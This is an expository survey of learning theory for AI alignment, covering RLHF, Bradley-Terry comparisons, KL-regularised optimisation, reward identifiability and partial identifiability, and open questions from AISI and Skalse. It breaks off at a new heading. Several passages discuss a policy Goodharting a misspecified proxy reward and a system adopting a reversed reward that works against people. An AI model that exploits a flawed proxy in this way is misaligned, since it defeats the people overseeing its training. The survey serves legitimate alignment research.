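# Learning-theoretic guarantees for preference learning and AI oversight

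## Basic terms and the questions put to learning theorists

Learning theory is the part of mathematics and computer science that studies what a learner can work out from data and how much data it needs. In its classical problems, the data include the right answers. For example, a learner sees correctly labelled photographs, and a theorem gives an upper limit on its error rate on new ones. Training an AI system to behave as people want does not fit this setting well, because nobody has a list of correct labels for good behaviour. Developers instead ask people for judgements, fit a scoring function to those judgements, and train the system to earn a high score. Fitting the scoring function is called preference learning. Oversight is the wider job of judging and correcting what a system does, including work that people cannot easily check.

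A learning-theoretic guarantee is a theorem that puts a limit on how bad the outcome of such a procedure can be, given a certain amount of data and a set of assumptions. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have listed the guarantees they want and put them to learning theorists as formal questions. A small example can introduce most of the vocabulary in those lists.

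### Prompts, answers and comparisons

A language model receives a prompt, x, and produces a response, y. People find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, so developers mostly show a person two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the answers of many language models. The prompt was a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change and recommended checking a recent source. The person preferred the response that named Ramaphosa (A below) to the outdated one (B).

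A policy π is a rule, possibly random, for choosing a response to a prompt, and π(y|x) is the probability that it responds to prompt x with y. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before anyone optimises it against a score. Developers usually sample from it to get responses for comparison. Suppose it produces A one time in five and B otherwise.

A reward function assigns a number to each response. The true reward, r, is the one people care about. Since nobody can write it down, training uses a proxy reward, r̂, which developers usually learn from human feedback. Let the true reward be 1 for response A and 0 for response B.

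To get from rewards to comparisons, theorists need an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

With a reward gap of 1, people prefer A to B about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises that to 95%, and a gap of 0 lowers it to 50%. The model rests on two strong assumptions, that a single number can measure how good a response is and that every judge makes mistakes at the same rate for the same gap. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding 100 to both rewards changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

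Developers fit the proxy by maximum likelihood, that is, they choose the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 73 prefer A. A reward gap of d gives this result a log-likelihood of 73 log σ(d) + 27 log σ(−d). The expression peaks where σ(d) = 0.73, at d = log(73/27) ≈ 0.99, close to the true gap of 1. (Logarithms are natural throughout.)

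A real model can produce far too many responses to assign each one a separate number. Developers usually remove a language model's last layer and use the rest to turn each prompt-response pair into a list of numbers (8,192 for LLaMA 70B). The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. If the lists stay fixed and only the weights change, maximum likelihood reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' lists. In practice, developers often train the whole network.

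### From a reward to behaviour

Once developers have a proxy they can train the policy to score well on it. Doing so without restraint is risky, because the policy may drift far from the responses that people compared and settle on ones that r̂ overrates. The usual objective therefore puts a price on moving away from the reference policy:

maximise E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average E runs over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same prompts and responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The positive number β sets the price. The objective has an exact solution:

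π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If r̂ puts A ahead of B by 1, the chance of A rises from 20% to 40% at β = 1, to 65% at β = 0.5 and above 99.9% at β = 0.1. A low price is welcome when the proxy is right. When the proxy prefers the wrong answer, the same formula makes the policy almost certain to give it.

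Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the whole sequence of collecting comparisons, fitting r̂, and then optimising the policy against it. A popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization, skips fitting a separate reward. Solving the formula above for r̂ gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

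Best-of-N does not train the model further. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines it as drawing N responses independently from the reference policy and returning the one that r̂ scores highest. With a proxy that ranks A above B, best-of-4 returns A whenever at least one of four draws is A, which happens 59% of the time. For best-of-16, the figure is 97%. The procedure has no explicit KL term, but its divergence from the reference policy is still small. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds this divergence by log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16.

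How well this works depends on coverage, which is how well the training data represents the responses the final policy will produce. For a given prompt and a policy π that we want to match, Huang and colleagues measure coverage as the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π, where π_ref is the reference policy. If π always answers A and π_ref answers A with probability 0.2, the average is 1/0.2 = 5. If π_ref answered A only once in a thousand times, the average would be 1,000.

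This matters because developers can check a proxy only on average, over the responses the reference policy tends to give. Suppose its mean squared error there is 0.01. The proxy can then be wrong by at most 0.22 on a response with probability 0.2, since a bigger error would push the average over 0.01, but it can be wrong by 3.2 on a response with probability 0.001. Optimisation favours high scores, so it tends to find the rare responses that the proxy scores too high. Regret measures the damage as the true reward lost by using the chosen policy instead of the best one. A policy that gives A 65% of the time and B otherwise has a regret of 0.35.

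A Markov decision process models a task with many steps. At each step the system is in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, and the policy's value is the expected discounted sum of rewards. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the model may search the web before it answers. Each search earns a reward of −0.1, and two searches always lead it to A. Searching twice then has a value of −0.1 − 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.62, while answering at once earns 0.2 on average. Much of the theory of RLHF treats each prompt as a separate one-step problem, called a contextual bandit.

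### What a guarantee contains

Most guarantees follow the template of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe a learner that uses m independent examples from an unknown distribution to choose a hypothesis from a class, aiming to minimize its expected loss on that same distribution. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this loss is within ε of the best in the class. Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to achieve this.

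The simplest case is estimating a single number, the share of people who prefer A to B. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, guarantees that if n is at least log(2/δ)/(2ε²), the share among n randomly chosen people lies within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ. An error of 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 people. Halving the error to 0.025 requires 2,952, while cutting δ fiftyfold, from 0.05 to 0.001, with the error kept at 0.05 requires only 1,521. Even this simple theorem has a data source (independent draws from one population), a measure of success and a bound. The guarantee does not apply if the developer surveys one population and deploys the model to another.

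*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives a fuller example. It studies how to pick a good response from several candidates. The learner's data are random prompts, each with k responses from the reference policy and a mark on every acceptable one. The paper makes two main assumptions. Realizability means that the true reward, here 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for others, lies in the class of functions the learner searches. Coverage means that the reference policy produces an acceptable response to almost any prompt with probability at least p. If p = 0.2, 15 candidates are enough to include an acceptable one at least 95% of the time. The learner succeeds on a new prompt if it picks an acceptable response from k fresh candidates. The desired guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner fails on at most a fraction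 ε of new prompts. The amount of data must suffice for every true reward in the class and every distribution of prompts.

δ and ε are easy to confuse. δ is the chance that the training sample was so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. ε is the rate of bad responses that remains when the guarantee holds. Even when both numbers are tiny, the theorem still allows some bad responses and doesn't determine which prompts will produce them.

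Realizability is the assumption most likely to fail. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) gives the example of two players, each trying to learn how the other plays. Each player's hypothesis class has to contain the other player, who is also a learner with a hypothesis class, and no one has yet found a general and natural class that contains its own learner. The usual fallback is an agnostic guarantee, which ensures only that the learner does about as well as the best hypothesis in its class, even if the truth lies outside that class. In supervised learning, many problems that are easy under realizability become computationally intractable without it, and in reinforcement learning the agnostic case usually needs an unmanageable amount of data. The same paper concludes that current results in learning theory are probably not enough to solve alignment.

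### Why a learned reward can be wrong

A third response in the example, C, is a long, fluent biography of the wrong man. Its true reward is −1, lower than B's, because readers are more likely to believe it.

Suppose first that the survey includes only A and B. Unlimited comparisons will fix the gap between their scores at exactly 1 and reveal nothing about C. A reward function that gives C a score of −1 fits the data perfectly, and so does one that gives it 10. The reward is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it up to harmless changes, such as adding a constant to every score. Leaving C's score undetermined can do harm because a fitted network will still give C some score, and if that score happens to be high, training will steer the policy towards C.

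Now suppose the survey includes all three pairs and the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, but only five judges compare each pair. The only problem is the small sample, and enough comparisons would fix it. With five judges, there is a 12% chance that most of those comparing A and B prefer B, even though A has the higher reward. With 25 judges, the chance falls to 0.7%.

Finally, suppose the survey covers all three pairs and has unlimited judges, but the judges do not know the answer and are impressed by length. They prefer C to A 73% of the time. The fitted reward is 2 for C, 1 for A and 0 for B, which matches the judges' preferences exactly. This is reward misspecification, a difference between the proxy and the true reward that more data of the same kind does not remove.

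A badly chosen loss function can have the same effect, as in an example from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua. A self-driving system learns to imitate human drivers and is scored on how well it predicts their paths. A poor model assigns a 50% probability to driving into a rare hazard. If such hazards appear in one scene in 100,000, that mistake adds only about 0.000007 to the average loss, and a trivial gain in predicting where people drift on wide roads outweighs it. The more dangerous model then gets the lower loss, even with ample data and faultless optimisation.

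### The questions

Many of the formal questions come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that launched a funding programme called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, its funding has since grown to £27 million, and its first 60 grants include work in learning theory. Applications have now closed, and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The research agenda still shows which questions the funders wanted answered. Joar Skalse, then finishing a doctorate at Oxford on the theory of reward learning, published another list of questions in 2025.

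The most exactly stated problem in AISI's *Learning Theory* concerns rewards over hidden states. People care about things like suffering or biodiversity, while a learner receives text and sensor readings. The formal setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the system sees observations and never the state itself. A true reward R depends on the hidden state. The learner chooses actions and now and then gets a label, such as a comparison or a score, for what has happened so far. In the running example the hidden state would include who really is president. AISI asks:

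- Under what conditions do the data that the learner could ever obtain identify R, and under what conditions do they not?
- Where R is identifiable, how many samples does it take to learn it to a given accuracy?
- Where it is not, can the learner at least find a lower function L and an upper function U, with L ≤ R ≤ U, "tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions"?

AISI calls the pair L and U a conservative envelope. If one action's reward is between 0.2 and 1.5 and another's is between −50 and 3, a cautious system can reject the second action without learning either reward exactly. A related request is for necessary and sufficient conditions under which a learned reward over hidden states is calibrated to the true one when the learner's starting beliefs are wrong. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* adds the question of what happens to a reward model when the judges see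 only part of the output.

Skalse starts with a different problem, how to measure the distance between two rewards. Subtracting one from the other works badly because numerical closeness doesn't track which action is best. Rewards of 0.001 and 0 for two actions are very close to rewards of 0 and 0.001, yet the best action differs, while rewards of 1 and 0 have the same best action as 1,000 and 0. Skalse asks for necessary and sufficient conditions for two rewards to rank all policies the same way, whatever the environment's transition probabilities, and for the corresponding conditions for them to share the same best policies. He also asks for distance measures based on these conditions. Much of his own work assumed unlimited data, and he wants upper and lower bounds on the number of samples each method of reward learning needs. He also asks how robust RLHF is when its model of human choice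 is wrong. He had studied this at length for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behaviour, but much less for comparisons.

Both lists also include questions about optimisation. Skalse asks how to optimise a reward known to be misspecified, and whether any cautious method has a provable guarantee. The problem is harder when several sources of information about preferences disagree. For example, people tend to say they like dark chocolate and then choose light. Ordinary Bayesian updating handles such a conflict badly if the assumed link between preferences and behaviour is wrong for even one source.

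AISI asks whether theorists can split the policy gradients of a given RLHF system into value-improving and Goodharting parts, and then bound how far proxy and true reward drift apart in the long run. A policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model raises the expected proxy reward fastest. An update that raises the proxy is value-improving if it also raises the true reward, and Goodharting if it doesn't. (The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) With the impressionable judges above, moving one percentage point of probability from B to A raises both rewards by 0.01. Moving it from B to C raises the proxy by 0.02 and lowers the true reward by 0.01. While most of the probability is on B, a single gradient step moves some of it to A and some to C.

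Other questions concern errors after training. Some oversight methods come with a proof that the system is honest, on average, in a fraction 1 − ε of training inputs. AISI asks whether anything can keep the error rate at ε during deployment, when the inputs change. Even a steady rate may be too high. If ε is 0.001, a system that gives a million answers a day gives about a thousand bad ones, and in some settings one is enough to cause large-scale harm. AISI therefore also asks whether methods like online training could work on candidate actions before the system takes them. Could a system decline risky questions while its overseer still learns as much as possible and total regret stays bounded? Can regret per step still shrink to zero in a world with irreversible traps, when the true environment lies outside the learner's class?

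Oversight is hardest when the judge is less capable than the system. In one approach, a weak supervisor (a less capable model or a person) labels the data used to train a more capable model, the strong student. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. Misfit is the disagreement that remains between the trained student and the supervisor's labels. AISI is looking for methods of this kind that provide a usable signal on long tasks and other tasks that people find hard to supervise.

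In debate, another approach, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges the transcript. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier theory mainly studied how to check a system that already knows the answer, and largely ignored how the system learns it. In the paper's setting, the debaters do not know in advance how the judge decides. They see the judge's verdict on each debate but never the correct answer, and the paper studies how many wrong answers they propose while learning. In the realizable case, every verdict comes from a judge whose rules lead to the correct answer when both debaters play optimally. In the misspecified case, up to k verdicts may be corrupt.

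In October 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua added a question that does not assume a single true reward. They describe the intended behaviour as a large population of separate requirements, each with its own loss function, distribution of situations and pass mark. A developer can train on only some of these requirements, so they ask how many the learner must see before it also satisfies the ones it has not seen.

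## What comparisons and demonstrations can reveal about a reward

A learner may be unable to work out the true reward even if it knows exactly how people turn their preferences into choices and can observe unlimited choices. Ng and Russell described the basic difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). If every action earns the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, so a constant reward explains anything an optimal person might do. Many less trivial rewards also explain the same behaviour.

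For rewards that depend only on the state, Ng and Russell gave an exact test. Write the reward as a list R with one number per state. Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a, and P_π the table under the observed policy. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of following the policy from each state. The inequality therefore requires the average value of the next state to be at least as high under the observed action as under any other action. A constant R always satisfies the inequality, because all states are then equally valuable. If R satisfies it, so does any positive multiple of R.

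### Changes to a reward that make no difference

A task with three states shows which differences between rewards matter. A model starts in state S with a question. It can answer at once, which earns 0.2 and leads to the final state E, or it can search, which earns −0.1. Searching leads with equal probability to M, where the model has a good source, or to E, because time has run out. In M, using the source earns 1 and ignoring it earns 0, and both lead to E. With γ = 0.9, searching and using any source found has a value of −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.35, compared with 0.2 for answering at once and −0.1 for searching but ignoring the source.

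Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. Three kinds of change leave the ordering of these policies alone:

- **Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Multiplying by 10 gives values of 3.5, 2 and −1.
- **Potential shaping** picks a number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for final states, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. Let Φ be 1 in M and 0 elsewhere. Finding a source now earns 0.8, using it earns 0 and ignoring it earns −1. The three values are still 0.35, 0.2 and −0.1, because whatever a policy gains by entering M it loses on leaving. Setting Φ(S) = 2 would lower all three by 2.
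- **S′-redistribution** changes the rewards for different next states but keeps their average for each state and action. A search could earn 0.9 when it finds a source and −1.1 when it doesn't, which still averages −0.1.

Some changes that look just as harmless do alter the ordering. Adding 1 to the reward for every step before the end gives values of 1.8 for searching and using the source, 1.35 for searching and ignoring it, and 1.2 for answering at once. Answering at once drops to last because it takes fewer steps. In a task that never ends, every policy would collect the same bonus. Raising the reward for ignoring the source from 0 to 0.9 leaves the best policy unchanged but raises the value of searching and ignoring the source to 0.305, above answering at once.

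Skalse and his Oxford colleague Alessandro Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that these three changes are the only ones. When the model can reach every state, two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if some combination of the three changes turns one reward into the other.

A policy that tosses a coin to choose between two others has the average of their values. Two value scales that order all such mixtures the same way can differ only in their unit and zero point, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this for prompts and responses. Once the units match, subtracting one reward from the other leaves a reward F under which all policies are equally good. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that every action in a reachable state s then has the same value V(s) under F. The average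 of F for any action must be V(s) minus γ times the average V of the next state. F is therefore potential shaping with Φ = −V, apart from redistribution.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, built a framework around such changes. They treat a data source as a function f that maps a reward to everything an unlimited supply of that data would show. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish the two rewards. Another function, g, maps a reward to what the developer wants to compute, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂).

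Their theorems state what remains undetermined for each source in a fixed environment:

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations (the full policy) | Any that keep the same set of optimal actions in every state |
| Noisily rational demonstrations (the full policy) | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with equal Φ in all starting states; any change to steps the model can never reach |
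| Bradley-Terry comparisons of any fragments of behaviour | Only changes to impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible steps and positive scaling; in some tasks, any change that preserves the order of single-step rewards and keeps zeros at zero |

An optimal demonstrator in the three-state task searches and uses the source. This behaviour fits both the true reward and the altered one in which ignoring the source earns 0.9. The difference between these rewards is harmless if the developer will compute the best policy for the same task, but it matters if training stops short of that policy or the objective includes a KL penalty, because the result then depends on how large the rewards are. The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time, and without that assumption a constant reward again fits the behaviour.

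A noisily rational demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's long-run value and λ sets how random the choices are. The choice frequencies reveal how much better one action is than another. If λ is known, they also determine the scale of the reward. The remaining ambiguity never affects the ordering of policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that a learner with the right model of the demonstrator therefore recovers the true ordering.

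Comparisons of fragments reveal more about a reward because a judge can compare a single step with an empty fragment, which has a reward of 0. If the judge prefers the step with probability p, its reward is log(p/(1 − p)). For example, a search with a reward of −0.1 is preferred to the empty fragment 47.5% of the time. Few developers would ask people to compare a step with nothing, and comparisons of whole episodes reveal less. They can't show whether the reward in the example comes from finding the source or from using it, though this ambiguity doesn't affect the ordering of policies.

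Judges who never make mistakes reveal less about a reward than judges whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. A successful search followed by use of the source has a total reward of 0.8, answering at once has 0.2, and a failed search has −0.1. If the reward for answering at once rises to 0.5, an error-free judge still ranks every fragment the same way, even though answering at once is now better than searching, which still averages 0.35. Bradley-Terry judges would reveal the change, because the share who prefer the successful search to the immediate answer would fall from 65% to 57%. As Skalse and colleagues stress, this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on seeing each comparison many times.

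### One free constant for each prompt

In the one-step setting of most RLHF theory, comparisons reveal only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so they determine the reward only up to a constant c(x) for each prompt. This constant does not affect the KL-regularised policy. Adding it to the reward multiplies both π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), for every response, and the normalising term Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels. With β = 1 and a reference probability of 0.2, response A from the earlier example gets a probability of 40% whether the rewards of A and B are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100.

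This holds only if the comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, directly or through others. Suppose judges compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the pairs. Each pair then has its own constant. Raising the rewards of C and D by 1 fits the data equally well, yet at β = 1 it multiplies their odds against A and B by 2.7. The constants also matter when a system compares prompts, for instance if it must decline any question whose best response has a negative reward.

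Demonstrations leave the same gap. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied people who maximise reward plus λ times the entropy (randomness) of their choices. They proved that the rewards consistent with a fully observed policy are exactly

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the next state),

where v can be any function of the state. With γ = 0, this reduces to λ log π(y|x) plus a free constant for each prompt. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free.

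### Observing behaviour in several environments

The free function v arises because a choice reveals only the sum of an action's immediate reward and its later benefits. Observing the same demonstrator with a different discount factor can separate the two. Let λ = 1 in the three-state task. With γ = 0.9, the demonstrator searches 57.2% of the time, so the log-odds of searching are 0.291. The demonstrator may value the source or may just enjoy searching. With γ = 0.5, searching falls to 50.7%, with log-odds of 0.028. Enjoyment of searching would not depend on γ, so the fall must come from later benefits. These contribute 0.263/0.4 ≈ 0.66 to the log-odds per unit of γ. The immediate advantage of searching is then 0.291 − 0.9 × 0.66 ≈ −0.3, which matches the difference between the true rewards, −0.1 − 0.2.

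Cao and colleagues proved that two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, identify the reward up to a single constant if they differ enough. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) expressed "enough" as a condition that a computer can check. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors and T¹_a and T²_a hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. They then stack the results for all actions into one matrix, which must have rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The condition held in all 100 of their randomly generated examples with 18 states and five actions, where the required rank was 35.

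The three-state task fails this test. Adding 5 to the reward of both actions in S would not change behaviour under any discount factor, because the model leaves S at once and never returns. Rolland and colleagues proved more generally that if part of the state evolves independently of everything the person does, as the weather does, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. If a chatbot's next prompt doesn't depend on its last answer, the prompt is such a variable, so the free constant for each prompt remains.

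Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner design the environments, which gives it much more power. They assume that rewards depend only on the state and that the person always acts optimally. The learner first offers choices between pairs of states, which halves the candidates for the best state each time, and finds the worst state the same way. For each state, it then offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best otherwise. The α at which the person is indifferent determines that state's reward relative to the best and worst. One environment can test all the states at once, so the learner needs only about 30 environments to estimate the rewards of 1,024 states to an accuracy of 0.001.

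The unit and zero point of the reward remain arbitrary, and the method must assume that the reward isn't constant. Amin and Singh considered such complete control over the environment unrealistic, so they also tested a learner that could only place walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. Even the best method limited to a single maze had an average error of more than 5 on the square whose reward it estimated least accurately.

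All these results assume that people discount later rewards exponentially, by the same factor at each step. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight such as 1/(1 + t) on a reward t steps away, fits people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. Before joining, the plan has a value of −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising has a value of −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person doesn't exercise. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals. For other kinds of discounting, Skalse and Abate proved that demonstrations do not in general contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy, even when the learner's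 model of the person is right.

### Using the reward somewhere new

An ambiguity in a reward that is harmless in one environment can cause harm in another. Suppose developers learn a reward for the three-state task from noisily rational demonstrations, and searches succeed 50% of the time in training but 60% after deployment. A reward of −49.6 for a successful search and 49.4 for a failed one averages −0.1 in training, so it fits the demonstrations perfectly. In deployment it averages −10, so a model that optimises it will never search, even though searching has become more worthwhile.

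Skalse and colleagues proved in general that S′-redistribution can give the expected reward in the new environment any value, for any state and action whose transition probabilities change. This is possible because a reward's averages under two different probability distributions can be set independently. A small change in the probabilities can move the average far only if some rewards are enormous. If all rewards lay between −1 and 1, the shift from 50% to 60% could move it by at most 0.2. The problem doesn't arise if the reward depends only on the state and action, or with Bradley-Terry comparisons of episodes, which reveal what each outcome of a search is worth.

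Transfer can also succeed without full identification. Rolland and colleagues showed that every reward that fits a person's behaviour in two environments gives the best policy in a third exactly when observing the person in the third would not narrow the set of rewards further. They tested this on a model of a firm's investment decisions, in which productivity varies independently of what the firm does. The rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but every reward that fitted behaviour under two low levels of volatility still gave the right policy when volatility was at least 15 times higher.

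Skalse asks when two rewards order policies the same way in every environment, and so which ambiguities in the reward are safe regardless of the environment. Positive scaling and potential shaping do not depend on the transition probabilities, but S′-redistribution does. The obvious conjecture is therefore that two rewards order policies the same way in every environment exactly when positive scaling and potential shaping can turn one into the other.

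Skalse found a counterexample in which two rewards rank policies the same way whatever the transition probabilities, but scaling and shaping cannot turn one into the other. Under the first reward, taking action a in state s₀ earns 1 if it leads to s₁ and 0.1 if it leads to s₂. The second reward swaps these two numbers, and every other step earns 0 under both. A policy can therefore earn something only by taking a in s₀, so both rewards rank policies by how often and how early they do this. Because the other steps earn 0 under both rewards, Φ must be 0 everywhere. That leaves only scaling, and no single multiplier turns 1 into 0.1 and 0.1 into 1.

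Skalse's question still seems to have no general answer. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) covers the reverse problem of when two sets of transition probabilities give the same optimal actions for every reward. For rewards that depend only on the state, in tasks that never end, the answer to Skalse's question follows from an older theorem by Amin and Singh. Two such rewards share their optimal policies in every environment exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The same condition determines when they order all policies alike, because rewards that do so must share their optimal policies, and positive scaling or adding a constant preserves the ordering.

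### Choosing for the worst remaining reward

When several rewards fit the feedback, most methods pick one and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead propose using the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the feedback. They choose the decision whose largest loss across these rewards is smallest. If the true reward is in the set, the actual loss can't exceed this worst-case loss, which they call the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. If it is too high, the developer must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

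The result depends on how the developer defines loss. In the earlier illustration of AISI's conservative envelope, one action has a reward between 0.2 and 1.5 and another between −50 and 3. If loss means regret, always taking the safer action has a worst-case regret of 2.8. Taking the dangerous action 5% of the time lowers this to 2.66, so the method sometimes takes an action whose reward could be −50. If loss means a low reward, the method always takes the safer action, which guarantees at least 0.2. A developer worried about catastrophe would want the second definition.

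We can also get an envelope directly from the feasible set by taking L and U to be the lowest and highest reward that any member assigns to each action. With comparisons alone, both are infinite, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the comparisons. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, but we can't learn how bad a catastrophe would be from an assumed limit. An envelope also discards information. If comparisons show that A beats B by 0.4 on this 0 to 1 scale, then A's reward lies between 0.4 and 1 and B's between 0 and 0.6. These ranges overlap, even though A is better under every reward in the set.

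Their guarantee for finite data covers a narrower task, estimating how much better one policy is than another. If the difference ranges from −0.1 to 0.5 across the feasible rewards, the best estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, with an error of at most 0.3. They also assume that the learner can see the state of the world, whereas AISI asked for an envelope around rewards that depend on hidden states.

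## Judges who err, see only part of the behaviour, or disagree

Theorems about what a learner can infer from comparisons and demonstrations assume that the learner knows how a person turns preferences into choices. If that assumption is wrong, the learner can infer the wrong reward even from unlimited data, and the data may contain no sign of the problem.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a learner that knows nothing about how rational a person is. It describes the person by two unknowns, a reward R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, so it includes every skill and bias. The learner sees the full policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p.

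Suppose someone in the three-state task finds a good source and ignores it. She may value good sources and have ignored this one by mistake. She may dislike using sources and have acted rationally. Or she may ignore every source out of habit and not care either way. Her behaviour fits any reward, because for every reward there is a planner that produces it. Watching a rational person in more environments can narrow down the reward, but it doesn't help when the person may not be rational, because for every reward there is still a planner that produces what she does in each environment.

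A system that acts on such evidence can do little to limit its worst-case regret. If two actions have unknown rewards between −1 and 1, choosing either one risks a regret of 2, and tossing a coin still risks an expected regret of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

Learners usually escape results like this by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that writes out the explanation. Take the simplest planner and reward that fit the behaviour. A few more lines of code can run that planner on that reward to obtain the behaviour, and then write out any of these alternatives:

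- a planner that always produces the observed behaviour, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

All of these explanations fit the behaviour perfectly and are almost as short as the simplest one, so a preference for simplicity can't exclude them. It also can't distinguish a sensible reward from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before applying p. This second explanation is barely longer than the first, but a system that adopted −R would work against the person at every step.

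"Almost as short" means up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that in any reasonable language the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record human biases in detail. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. They have no proof of the conjecture, but the argument about reversed rewards doesn't depend on it.

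People often agree about what someone else wants and about when that person is making a mistake, so they must share assumptions that observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will make the problem solvable. For example, if the learner assumes that in every state the person takes the best action more often than any other, it knows that the best policy is to do what the person does most often, and it can rule out the planner that reverses the reward. But it will also mistake every habitual error for a preference. If someone joins a gym and never exercises, the learner will conclude that they want to be a member without exercising.

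### Small errors in the model of the person

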